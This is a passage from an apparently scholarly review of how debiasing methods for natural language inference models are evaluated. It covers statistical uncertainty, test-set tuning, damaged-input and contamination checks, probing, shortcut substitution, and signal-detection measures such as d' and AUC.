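Even a model that gave the same answers after every training run would score differently on a different sample of test pairs. If the true accuracy is p and the test has n independent items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model with 75% accuracy on the 277 pairs of RTE's GLUE development set, this is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 277) = 0.026,

or 2.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 70% to 80%. One pair is worth 0.36 points.

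Many reported differences are smaller than this. For example, BERT large beat BERT base on RTE by 2.2 points, or six pairs. The other transfer sets are larger, and BERT base's standard error is about 0.7 points on SICK's test set and 1.0 on SciTail's. But RTE makes up a quarter of the transfer average that Liu and colleagues report, and its sampling error alone gives that average a standard error of about 0.65 points. The debiased models scored 0.1 to 2.1 points lower on that average.

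If two models were tested on separate samples of 277 pairs, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be 3.7 points. Researchers normally test both models on the same pairs, which allows a more precise comparison. A paired test counts only the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest don't show which model is better.

Suppose a new model gets six more RTE pairs right than an old one. If it corrected six errors and made no new ones, chance would produce a split that uneven only 3% of the time. If it corrected 33 errors and made 27 new ones, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. Each model's accuracy is the same in both cases, so readers can tell them apart only if a paper reports the numbers of corrected and new errors or releases the models' answers.

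Models can disagree on RTE more than their accuracies suggest. When Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on RTE's own training data, two models that started from the same pretrained checkpoint agreed on only 74% of the test pairs. With 26% disagreement, the paired standard error of the difference in accuracy is still about 3 points. Models trained on MNLI may agree more, but comparing one run of each model on RTE is unlikely to settle a difference of two points.

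A paired test on one run of each model also compares only those two runs, not the training methods. Sellam and colleagues designed the *Multi-Bootstrap* to account for both seeds and test items. It randomly samples the pretraining seeds and the test items, both with replacement, and calculates the difference between the two methods. It repeats this many times, say 1,000, and uses the share of samples in which the new method does worse as a p-value.

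"The MultiBERTs" used the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples both seeds and test examples, to check whether pretraining BERT for two million steps is better than one million, with five seeds and a model fine-tuned on each task. The extra training raised MNLI accuracy by 0.7 points (p < 0.001) and RTE accuracy by 1.1 points, though the RTE gain was less certain (p = 0.14). Resampling only seeds or only test examples can mislead. In the paper's study of gender bias, one comparison had p = 0.13 when both were resampled and p = 0.005 when only the seeds were.

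For HANS, this procedure would be safer if it resampled whole templates rather than single items, because items from the same template behave alike.

### Tuning on the test

Researchers also choose when to stop training and how strongly to debias. If they make these choices using data from the target test set, the score no longer shows how the model performs on data it wasn't tuned for.

Liu and colleagues measured this effect for ordinary BERT base trained on MNLI. They selected the model in three ways: on MNLI's development set, on a mixture of that set and the transfer sets' development sets, and separately for each test set, on its own development set (the "oracle").

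| Test set | In-domain | Mixed | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 75.4 | 75.5 | 75.5 |
| SICK | 54.2 | 54.3 | 55.2 |
| SciTail | 66.1 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| DNLI | 54.2 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| ANLI | 27.7 | 27.4 | 28.0 |

Oracle selection raised the score by 1.0 point on SICK, 1.2 on SciTail and 2.5 on DNLI, with no change to the training method. Liu and colleagues used in-domain selection for their main results, partly because using the oracle throughout required too many resources.

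Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tuned the strength of debiasing on each transfer set's development set, choosing from seven values. They argue that test sets share different amounts of SNLI's bias and so need different amounts of debiasing. Tuning this way is reasonable for someone who has labelled examples from the target set and wants the best model for it. But ordinary BERT has no debiasing strength to tune, so it couldn't benefit from this step. Debiased focal loss gained 0.9 points on SICK and 1.7 on SciTail, not far from what oracle selection gave Liu and colleagues without debiasing. The product of experts gained 3.8 points on SciTail, which is harder to explain by tuning on the target set.

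HANS has no development set. According to Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, Clark and colleagues followed earlier work and selected a model on the test set itself. To compare on equal terms, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tried five values of γ, the exponent in focal loss, on the HANS test set. The best value, 3, gave a score of 72.0%, which they describe as 2.8 points better than Clark and colleagues' best result of 69.2%. That result came from simple reweighting without such tuning. With γ at its default of 2, focal loss and simple reweighting were tied.

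When a model's setting is chosen because it scored best, part of its advantage can be luck. If five settings were equally good, each had a single run, and scores varied across seeds as much as Zhou and colleagues found, the best of the five would on average score 1.8 points above its true level. Averaging several runs per setting, as Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did, reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

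Choosing when to stop training can matter just as much. Zhou and colleagues saved BERT 117 times during training and split each analysis set into a large part for choosing a saved version and a small part for testing. Compared with choosing on MNLI, choosing on the analysis set raised accuracy from 61.6% to 64.3% on HANS, from 57.3% to 59.3% on SICK, and from 59.9% to 66.0% on the word overlap stress test, but made almost no difference on SNLI-Hard. Scores still varied between seeds, and on the word overlap test they varied three times as much as when choosing on MNLI.

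Selecting a model by its MNLI accuracy may miss the models that do best on other test sets. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on MNLI and SNLI rose and fell together during training (a correlation above 0.95), but that neither tracked most of the analysis sets well. Teney and colleagues point out that when out-of-distribution accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises, selecting on in-distribution accuracy necessarily misses the models that do best out of distribution. A debiasing method could therefore look useless because the researchers kept the wrong version of the model. One solution is to tune on one out-of-distribution set and report the results on others.

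Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested transfer from SNLI to the GLUE diagnostic set. That set has no development set, so they tuned on the mismatched half of MNLI, which is out-of-distribution for a model trained on SNLI. BERT gained 0.7 points with focal loss and 0.6 with the product of experts. The diagnostic set has about 1,100 pairs, so a gain of 0.7 points is about eight pairs, and the standard error of each score is about 1.5 points.

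## Damaged inputs, benchmark exposure and model internals as evidence

A model can label a pair correctly by understanding it or by using a shortcut, and its accuracy doesn't show which. An adversarial suite can expose only the shortcuts it targets. Researchers have also tried three broader checks: removing words that a real inference needs, finding out whether the test was in the model's pretraining data, and examining the model's internal representations.

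### Removing the nouns

Removing the nouns from "The nurse who thanked the pilot lives in Oslo" and "The nurse didn't thank the pilot" leaves "The who thanked the lives in" and "The didn't thank the". A reader can only guess whether the two sentences are about the same people, but a model that associates "didn't" with contradiction still labels the pair correctly. If a model stays accurate on many such pairs, they can be labeled without being understood.

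In their 2026 study, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran this check on eight large language models and several fine-tuned encoders, the family that includes BERT and RoBERTa. They damaged the sentences in 19 ways, such as removing all nouns, removing all verbs or shuffling the words. To compare models and datasets with different starting scores, they calculate the share of above-chance performance that a model retains:

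R = 100 × (accuracy on damaged items − chance) / (accuracy on intact items − chance).

RoBERTa base, trained on intact MNLI pairs, scores 87.8% on MNLI and 72.8% when the nouns are removed. Chance is 33.3% with three labels, so R = 100 × 39.5 / 54.5, or about 72%. On RTE, removing the nouns lowers the accuracy of a RoBERTa trained for that task from 70.8% to 54.0%. This 17-point drop is close to the 15-point drop on MNLI, but chance on RTE's two labels is 50%, so R is only 19%.

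The table gives each model's accuracy on intact items and the share of that accuracy it retains when nouns are removed. The ANLI figures are averages over the three rounds, and the RoBERTa result on ANLI comes from the larger model that Nie and colleagues released.

| Model | MNLI | RTE | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8 / 72 | 70.8 / 19 | 56.1 / 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 / 63 | 91.3 / 40 | 75.2 / 29 |
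| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 / 70 | 90.6 / 30 | 61.6 / 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 / 68 | 87.0 / 40 | 51.4 / 14 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 / 47 | 80.9 / 29 | 55.6 / 25 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 / 56 | 80.1 / 48 | 71.4 / 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 / 49 | 88.5 / 37 | 57.7 / 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 / 36 | 85.6 / 17 | 63.6 / 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8 / 43 | 88.8 / 34 | 77.9 / 38 |

All the models except Grok 4.7 answer directly. Those models retain 36% to 72% on MNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers were trying to fool a model. They retain 17% to 48% on RTE, but RTE has only 277 items, so each share is uncertain by roughly 13 points either way. Model size makes little difference to the share retained. The two OLMo models, which trained on the same data, retain nearly the same share on MNLI, although the larger one scores ten points higher on intact ANLI.

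MNLI shows the same weakness when the training data is damaged. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained RoBERTa on MNLI pairs with the nouns removed, it still scored 85.8% on intact pairs, two points less than after normal training.

Shortcuts explain only part of the gap between MNLI and ANLI, because ANLI's items depend more on particular details. With only the numbers removed, the four models that the researchers ran themselves kept 96% to 98% of their performance on MNLI but 65% to 71% on ANLI. Removing numbers would lower performance on a dataset full of questions about dates and quantities whether or not it contained shortcuts.

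### When a model drifts to one answer

Damaged input often pushes a language model towards a single label. When nouns were removed, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to 96% of MNLI pairs and 99% of RTE pairs. Raw accuracy then falls close to the score for always giving one answer, even if the model still assigns some pairs a higher probability of entailment than others.

*Centred accuracy* corrects for this. The model scores each possible answer based on the probability that the answer's word comes next. For each kind of damage, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis average each answer's score over all the items, subtract that average from the answer's score on each item, and then pick the highest-scoring answer. They don't need the correct labels to do this.

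Suppose a model scores "no" 2.0 higher than "yes" on average, 0.5 higher on a pair that is entailed and 3.5 higher on a pair that isn't. Its raw answer is "no" for both pairs, which is wrong for the first. Centring subtracts the average of 2.0, so "yes" leads by 1.5 on the first pair and "no" leads by 1.5 on the second, and both answers are right. The correction can be large, as with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which retains 22% on MNLI by raw accuracy and 49% by centred accuracy.

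Centring suits test sets with balanced labels. It would work well on HANS, where many results depend on how readily a model predicts "entailment". On SICK, 57% of the pairs are neutral, so a preference for "neutral" is partly justified, and centring would remove some of the justified part. Centred accuracy is also not what a user would get from the model, because the correction needs a whole batch of items.

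Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 don't provide answer scores, so their figures in the table use raw accuracy and may be too low. Mistral's figures are the lowest in the MNLI and RTE columns. Without them, the ranges for models that answer directly would start at 47% for MNLI and 19% for RTE.

The missing scores also complicate the one exception to the pattern. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, retains nearly as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%), and does better on intact ANLI than on intact MNLI. Reasoning may help a model reconstruct what is missing, but one reasoning model isn't enough to show that reasoning models behave differently. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested it on only 400 items per task, which makes its MNLI share uncertain by about 13 points, and the model with the next-smallest gap is Mistral, the only other model without answer scores.

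### Which cues survive

To find out what the models were using, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis split MNLI into "easy" pairs, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets right, and the rest. With the nouns removed, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the easy pairs than on the others, OLMo 3 7B lost 4.0 less, and Qwen3.8-27B lost 2.0 less. With only the nouns and verbs kept, the three models instead lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on the easy pairs. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes "not", "no" and "never", the strongest cues in MNLI's hypotheses, and the reversal is hard to explain unless these models were using such words.

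Results for the other models are less clear. On MNLI with nouns removed, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points *more* on the easy pairs, and Mistral and Grok showed no reliable difference under any damage. They may use cues that a simple word-counting classifier misses, such as word overlap.

Even a clear result shows only what a model can do with fragments. A model that relies on "not" when the nouns are missing may still use the whole sentence when it has one. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* supports this distinction with 300 SNLI pairs whose premises were rewritten to change the label. RoBERTa gave the new label 73% of the time on average, while a word-counting classifier did so 16% of the time. RoBERTa didn't always follow the new premise, and it did worst on pairs that had changed from neutral to entailment, getting only 42% right.

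### Did the models remember the test?

A model could also do well on damaged MNLI pairs because it saw the originals in pretraining and recognises what is left of them. OLMo's pretraining data is public, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search an earlier version of it for 13-word sequences from the test items. They found the premises of 72% of the items in ANLI's first round and 71% in its second, but only 21% in MNLI. They found only 1% to 4% of the MNLI and ANLI hypotheses that had at least 13 words. So OLMo was trained on many of the Wikipedia passages behind ANLI, but few of the test items themselves.

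If memory protects a model against damaged inputs, accuracy should fall less on items with a familiar premise. The researchers compared familiar and unfamiliar items for four models, four test sets (MNLI and the three rounds of ANLI) and five kinds of damage, which makes 80 comparisons. The average difference was −0.8 points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in seven comparisons, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four. This is good evidence that familiarity with the source text doesn't help much. It is weaker evidence about memory of whole items, because the search found too few of those to compare and, by looking for exact wording, misses reformatted copies.

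New items avoid the problem. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and had two language models outside the study write the hypotheses. The models wrote some hypotheses from MNLI's instructions and examples, and others from instructions that ruled out the best-known cues. Volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers kept only pairs where every volunteer's label matched it. That left 168 pairs in MNLI's style, 148 without cues, and 52 made from successive versions of the same Wikipedia article. About 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions contain a negation, and none of the cue-free ones do.

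The table shows the share of above-chance performance that each model retains on the two written sets.

| Model | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
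| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

All eight models retain more on the MNLI-style items when the nouns are removed, and the seven tested with only nouns and verbs retain more on the cue-free items. The models can't have memorised any of these pairs, so cues must explain at least part of MNLI's resistance to damage. All eight also retain more on the new MNLI-style items than on MNLI itself, the opposite of what memorisation would produce, although the new items are easier.

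But the effect of the cues is limited. Without nouns, the models retain on average 13 points more on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free ones, which is less than half of the 29-point gap between MNLI and ANLI. The rest may come from ANLI's difficulty and its dependence on details. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, so cues are not the only difference between the two written sets. Most items have only one annotator's label.

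Every model scored between 93% and 98% on intact cue-free items. The models can evidently draw simple inferences without the usual cues, even though MNLI doesn't require them to.

### Exposure to RTE, SICK, HANS and SciTail

The new items provide less evidence about the older transfer sets. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested RTE, where their hypothesis-only classifier scored 47.7%, below chance. Cues in the hypothesis therefore can't explain the accuracy that models retain on RTE after words are removed, but overlap between the remaining words might. They didn't compare familiar with unfamiliar RTE items, and they didn't test SICK, SciTail or HANS.

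How far a model has met these sets depends heavily on its pretraining data. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched four large text collections for the test items of many benchmarks:

| Test set | C4 | OSCAR | The Pile | RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 67.5% |
| SICK | 0.3% | 0.2% | 4.8% | 52.6% |
| MNLI matched | 1.7% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| GLUE diagnostic | 2.0% | 1.5% | 5.1% | 6.2% |

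A model trained on RedPajama would have seen most of RTE and half of SICK, while one trained on C4 would have seen almost none of either. A model that has seen an item's text may not have seen its label, and these percentages don't show how much any score rose. Still, a high RTE score from a model with secret training data is weak evidence of inference, and the MNLI results can't remove that doubt. The BERT debiasing experiments are less exposed to this problem because Google pretrained BERT on books and Wikipedia rather than on the wider web.

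HANS seems less contaminated. Madaan and colleagues trained models with 8 and 70 billion parameters from scratch and searched their training data for sequences of eight words or word pieces from the test items. They found little or nothing from HANS. They did find large parts of MNLI and SNLI, probably because the premises come from public sources, but this overlap hardly raised the scores. The search might miss copies of many HANS sentences because they are so short. It would also miss new sentences made from HANS's templates, and training on those can greatly raise a HANS score. The result applies only to those two models' training data.

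A text search for SciTail's premises would be hard to interpret, because they are ordinary web sentences and a web collection may well contain many of them without the hypotheses or labels. Searching for the hypotheses, which SciTail's makers wrote from exam questions, would be more useful.

A model may also know the answer without having seen the test. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested models on 1,519 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies passages of evidence. A classifier that saw only the questions did no better than the majority baseline. Yet without the evidence, five language models retained 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, measured by how well their scores separated "yes" from "no". Biomedical knowledge is the most likely reason. In a transfer set about real events, a model could similarly answer from knowledge rather than inference.

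### Can a shortcut still be read from a debiased model?

Researchers can look inside the model instead of changing the input. BERT turns each sentence pair into a vector, from which a final layer predicts the label. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some other property from that vector, such as whether every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. If debiasing had erased a shortcut from the model, a probe should predict the property behind that shortcut less accurately.

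Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found the opposite. They trained BERT on MNLI both normally and with several debiasing methods, using five seeds for each, then trained linear probes on the resulting vectors. Half of the probes' examples had complete word overlap and half didn't, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

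The probe's accuracy was 89% for ordinary BERT, which leaves little room to compare models, so they also measured *compression*. Sending 18,542 yes-or-no labels takes 18,542 bits if the receiver has no information about them. If sender and receiver both have the vectors and train the same probe as the labels arrive, later labels take fewer bits. Compression is 18,542 divided by the total number of bits sent with the probe, and it is higher when a probe can learn the property from few examples. Ordinary BERT's compression of 3.2 means these labels took about 5,800 bits.

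| Training on MNLI | Overlap: compression | Overlap: HANS, not entailed | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Product of experts | 4.0 | 65.3 | 4.2 | 17.4 |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.0 | 67.4 | 4.4 | 28.4 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 53.2 | 4.3 | 18.4 |
| Debiased focal loss, tiny BERT as bias-only model | 4.9 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |

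Every debiased model did better on HANS, but the shortcut also became easier to read from its vectors. Strengthening the focal loss by raising γ from 1 to 4 made it easier still. General linguistic properties such as tense became hardly any more readable, so the debiased vectors didn't simply contain more information of every kind.

The relation between the two effects is less certain. Mendelson and Belinkov calculated seven correlations between compression and improvement on a harder test set, across different shortcuts and datasets. Six were positive, between 0.29 and 0.76, and one was −0.26. Each was calculated from only six to eight models, so none can be clearly distinguished from zero. After training on SNLI, two debiasing methods improved HANS scores while making the overlap shortcut slightly harder to read.

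One possible explanation is that a model has to detect overlap to treat it with caution. That would be harmless, and even useful, if the model then gave more weight to word order, but less welcome if it had learned to reject overlapping pairs. A probe can't distinguish these cases, or even show that the final layer uses overlap at all.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can detect a feature in a model's representations even when the model doesn't use it for its task. They trained several older models on 69,652 MNLI pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it couldn't help the models choose a label. Yet a probe could still tell past from present in new sentences with 78–83% accuracy, almost the same as for models trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. Much of this information came from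 the models' pretrained word vectors. When the researchers instead trained the word vectors from scratch on MNLI, the probe's accuracy fell to 60–63%.

### Comparing errors with the bias-only model

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues looked at a model's predictions instead. They computed the losses of the main model and the bias-only model on each test item, then correlated the two across the test set. A main model that relies on the shortcut should be confident and right where the bias-only model is, and wrong where that model is wrong, which gives a high correlation.

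Both the product of experts and debiased focal loss lowered the correlation. On MNLI, the product of experts lowered it more and did better on the hard pairs. On HANS, focal loss did better on both measures. These findings don't contradict Mendelson and Belinkov's result, because a model can represent overlap more clearly even when fewer of its predictions depend on it. A model's predictions are more direct evidence of whether it relies on a shortcut than its representations are.

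However, a lower correlation doesn't show what replaced the shortcut. A model that guessed at random would have a correlation near zero, and so would one that had switched to an unrelated shortcut.

### Replacing one shortcut with another

Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, tested for such a switch by planting two shortcuts in the same training data and debiasing BERT against only one. They built six tasks, three with number sequences and three with sentences. In the lexical task, the model must judge whether "What the group hate most is the sickness" entails the same sentence with "illness" in place of "sickness". The targeted shortcut was the verb: "like" marked entailed pairs and "love" marked the others. The hidden shortcut was an opening phrase that matched across the two sentences in entailed pairs and differed in the others.

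Each cell below shows, in order, how often the model's answer agreed with the targeted cue, how often it agreed with the hidden cue, and the model's accuracy on pairs with neither cue. For the first two numbers, 50% means the cue had no influence.

| Training | Lexical | Logical | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 / 75 / 68 | 85 / 64 / 100 | 92 / 73 / 50 |
| Reweighting | 49 / 100 / 67 | 49 / 90 / 100 | 47 / 100 / 51 |
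| Product of experts | 50 / 100 / 70 | 50 / 75 / 94 | 48 / 100 / 51 |
| Confidence regularisation | 42 / 83 / 67 | 55 / 63 / 99 | 68 / 65 / 50 |

Reweighting and the product of experts almost eliminated the influence of the targeted cue but increased reliance on the hidden cue in all six tasks. In the commonsense task, which requires working out whom a pronoun refers to, the debiased models always followed the hidden cue and did no better than chance without it. In an adversarial test aimed at the targeted cue, the debiasing would have appeared completely successful. Confidence regularisation increased reliance on the hidden cue in three tasks and reduced it in the other three. DeBERTa-large, a larger and newer model, behaved much like BERT on the three sentence tasks.

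The planted cues are stronger and cleaner than most real ones, so we can't infer from these numbers how often a switch happens in MNLI. Debiasing BERT against hypothesis artefacts, for example, had little effect on its HANS score, so it doesn't seem to have made the model rely more on word overlap. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes similar switches elsewhere. Image classifiers relied more on a second shortcut after training against the first. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, went from favouring long answers to favouring short ones and became less accurate.

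Ravichander and colleagues also repeated the experiment without a hidden cue, so the debiased model had only the task itself to learn from. BERT still scored just 50% to 53% on the commonsense pairs, whichever debiasing method they used.

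## Whether better scores show more robust inference

A table with one column for an adversarial suite and another for a transfer suite invites an argument in four steps:

1. The debiased model scores higher on test sets where the shortcut fails.
2. So it relies less on the shortcut.
3. It also scores higher, or at least no lower, on independent test sets.
4. So it infers more robustly.

Researchers have good reasons to publish such tables. McCoy and colleagues argue that a test set from the same distribution as the training data may not show whether a model has learned the intended task. Belinkov and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task in which the sentences are strings of letters, and the premise entails the hypothesis if both start with the same letter. In the training data, every entailed hypothesis also ends in "c". An ordinary model learned to rely on the "c" and scored 50% on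 a test without it, while strong enough debiasing raised the score to 100%. Liu and colleagues report many test sets side by side because, in their first trials, methods that helped on one adversarial set could hurt on others and on the transfer sets. They found no method that helps on every adversarial set.

The opening claim is a measurement, and most doubts about it concern random seeds and tuning. But the shortcut fails on only half of the HANS examples, so an overall HANS score isn't quite a score "where the shortcut fails".

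### Does a higher HANS score mean less reliance on the shortcut?

The strongest reason to doubt that better scores show more robust inference is that a model can gain on HANS just by answering "not entailed" more often. Suppose a model gives each item a score for entailment and answers "entailment" when the score is above a cut-off. The following invented numbers show 100 entailed and 100 non-entailed HANS items grouped by score.

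| Score for entailment | Entailed items | Items not entailed |
|---|---|---|
| High | 85 | 45 |
| Middle | 13 | 27 |
| Low | 2 | 28 |

If the cut-off lies below the middle band, the model gets 98% of the entailed items and 28% of the others right, or 63% overall. If the cut-off moves above the middle band and every score stays the same, the model gets 85% of the entailed items and 55% of the others right, or 70% overall. Overall accuracy rises by seven points, but the model is no better at telling the two kinds of item apart.

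Such a shift can also raise or lower a transfer score. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it lowers accuracy on a transfer set's entailed pairs from 85% to 75% and raises accuracy on the other pairs from 70% to 80%. If a share p of the pairs is entailed, the score changes by 10(1 − p) − 10p points:

| Share of pairs entailed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 74.5 | 78.5 | +4 |
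| 50% | 77.5 | 77.5 | 0 |
| 70% | 80.5 | 76.5 | −4 |

About 40% of SciTail's test pairs and 53% of RTE's development pairs are entailed, so this shift would raise the SciTail score by two points and lower the RTE score by half a point. A researcher who tested on HANS and SciTail would see both scores rise, and could complete the four-step argument even though the model had learned nothing about inference.

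Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of perception, offers a way to separate the two effects. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to language models' decisions about when to act. For NLI, let H be the share of entailed items that a model accepts as entailed, and F the share of non-entailed items that it wrongly accepts. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The sensitivity d' measures how well the model separates the two kinds of item. The criterion c measures where its cut-off lies, and a higher c means that the model is more reluctant to answer "entailment".

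The next table applies these formulas to published results. The PAWS task is to decide whether two questions with nearly the same words are duplicates, so "duplicate" replaces "entailment". The PAWS results come from Utama and colleagues, and the HANS results come from *Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022).

| Test | Model | Accuracy on entailed or duplicate items | Accuracy on the others | d' | c |
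|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | BERT, ordinary | 96.9 | 9.8 | 0.57 | −1.58 |
| PAWS | BERT, confidence regularisation | 91.0 | 19.8 | 0.49 | −1.09 |
| PAWS | BERT, product of experts | 71.0 | 49.9 | 0.55 | −0.28 |
| HANS | BERT, ordinary | 98.5 | 29.3 | 1.63 | −1.36 |
| HANS | BERT, further training on hard pairs | 91.8 | 55.9 | 1.54 | −0.62 |
| HANS | BERT, product of experts | 71.6 | 62.2 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
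| HANS | RoBERTa, ordinary | 98.5 | 48.2 | 2.12 | −1.11 |

On PAWS, the product of experts raised the average of the two accuracies by seven points but left d' almost unchanged, so a shift in the cut-off could explain the whole gain. On HANS, neither debiased version of BERT has a higher d' than ordinary BERT, although their overall scores are 3 and 10 points higher. Similarly, He and colleagues report that a model trained without the pairs that a bias-only model can solve did better on non-entailed HANS items but much worse on entailed ones.

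The falls in d' do not prove that debiasing made the models worse. The formula assumes that scores are normally distributed and equally spread for both kinds of item. In the invented HANS example, d' falls from 1.47 to 1.16 though no score changes. d' is also very sensitive to small changes in acceptance rates near 100%. If ordinary BERT had accepted 97% of the entailed items instead of 98.5%, its d' would be 0.29 lower.

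AUC avoids these assumptions. It is the area under the curve that plots H against F for every possible cut-off, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen entailed item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-entailed one, with ties counting half. In the invented example it is 72% for both cut-offs. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis use AUC alongside centred accuracy in their tests with damaged sentences. Researchers need the model's scores, not just its answers, to compute AUC.

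Accuracy by label can sometimes show whether a changed cut-off explains a model's advantage, even without the models' output scores. Ordinary RoBERTa accepts as many entailed items as ordinary BERT and rejects 19 percentage points more of the others, so changing BERT's cut-off could not produce the same result. Overall accuracy can hide this kind of difference. On HANS, BERT with further training on hard pairs scores 73.8% and ordinary RoBERTa scores 73.3%, but RoBERTa does so without rejecting more true entailments than ordinary BERT.

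For a prompted model, the prompt can move the cut-off too. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested manipulations meant to change language models' response bias, such as telling a model how common each answer is. They mainly moved the cut-off, while d' changed by 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction. A model may therefore get different HANS scores with different prompts even if it separates the items equally well. A shift in the cut-off is a likely reason GPT-4o scored higher on HANS when the prompt included sentence diagrams.

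However, a model that used to accept nearly every hypothesis whose words all occur in the premise, and now rejects many of them, does give overlap less weight. HANS can't show whether the change is specific to overlap, because every HANS item has complete overlap. Rajaee and colleagues therefore also tested their models on SNLI pairs sorted by overlap. Among pairs with complete overlap, debiasing improved results on non-entailed pairs but worsened them somewhat on entailed ones. Where overlap was low, it made little difference or did harm. The gain was therefore at least partly specific to overlap. The model relies less on overlap in this narrow sense, but it may not have learned a better way to judge entailment.

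The reduction can also be uneven. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues applied debiased focal loss, accuracy on non-entailed subsequence items rose from 7% to 24%, a large improvement, but the model still wrongly accepted about three quarters of them.

The source of these gains is less clear than the usual explanation suggests. The "further training" in the table used 66,000 MNLI pairs that a simple word-averaging model had never learned or had learned and then forgotten. Non-entailed pairs with complete overlap are unusually common in this set, but they do not seem to explain much of the HANS gain, because the score hardly changed when Rajaee and colleagues removed them. They do not establish what the model learned from the remaining pairs.

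Editing individual examples, as in the rewriting test from *UNMASK*, gives more direct evidence that a model relies on a cue. Before that test, a screening step checks whether the model gives the cue's usual label more often on pairs where the cue is present but that label is wrong than on pairs without the cue. A model that favours one label regardless of the cue would do so in both cases. Running both checks before and after debiasing would support the claim of reduced reliance much better than a HANS total.

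### Do independent test sets confirm the improvement?

A transfer set is meant to check whether a model has merely learned to pass the adversarial test. But if the transfer set shares a shortcut with the training data, a model that reasons better can score lower on it. Suppose 80% of the high-overlap pairs in a transfer set are entailed. On these pairs, a model that always answers "entailment" scores 80%, while a model that ignores overlap and is right 75% of the time scores 75%. If only half of the pairs were entailed, the first model would score 50% and the second would still score 75%.

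Belinkov and colleagues suggest a check for shared artefacts. They trained a hypothesis-only model on SNLI and tested it on their transfer sets. It scored below the majority baseline on all of them except MNLI, where it scored 10 points above. They concluded that the artefacts in the other sets differ from SNLI's. The check is useful, but it should also use AUC or accuracy by label. A model trained on SNLI's balanced labels could pick up real cues in SICK and still score below the majority baseline, which is high because many SICK pairs are neutral. A hypothesis-only model also doesn't detect shared word overlap, which is the more relevant shortcut for a model debiased to improve its performance on HANS.

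A higher transfer score can also be misleading. One method that Belinkov and colleagues tested raised accuracy on ADD-ONE-RTE from 66% to 83%, but the same model's accuracy on SNLI fell by almost 50 points to about 35%, roughly what a model gets by giving every pair the same answer. The model had probably almost stopped doing inference, and most pairs in ADD-ONE-RTE presumably have the label it now gave most often. Readers can see the problem only because the paper reports each selected model's SNLI score alongside its transfer score. The other method looks more trustworthy because it improved results on nine of the twelve sets, mostly by small amounts, and lowered SNLI accuracy by 1.1 points on average.

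Rajaee and colleagues' product-of-experts BERT improved on both suites, gaining 3 points on HANS and almost 15 on WANLI (from 56.9% to 71.6%). But only 37% of WANLI's pairs are entailed. If the researchers merged "neutral" and "contradiction" when they scored WANLI, as they describe doing for their data in general, then always answering "not entailed" would score about 63%, more than ordinary BERT does. On HANS, the product-of-experts model gave that answer much more often than ordinary BERT. The WANLI gain may therefore have the same cause as the HANS gain, in which case it isn't independent evidence of more robust inference.

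Labelling conventions create a similar problem. SICK defines contradiction more narrowly than SNLI, so any change in training that makes a model answer "contradiction" less often could raise its SICK score without improving its inference.

Transfer sets are still useful despite these objections, which apply more to some sets than others. No single shift in a model's predicted labels can raise its scores on all sets when their label shares and conventions differ widely. If a model improves on many such sets, and on each label within them, better inference becomes the most plausible explanation, whereas a higher average over the sets is weaker evidence.

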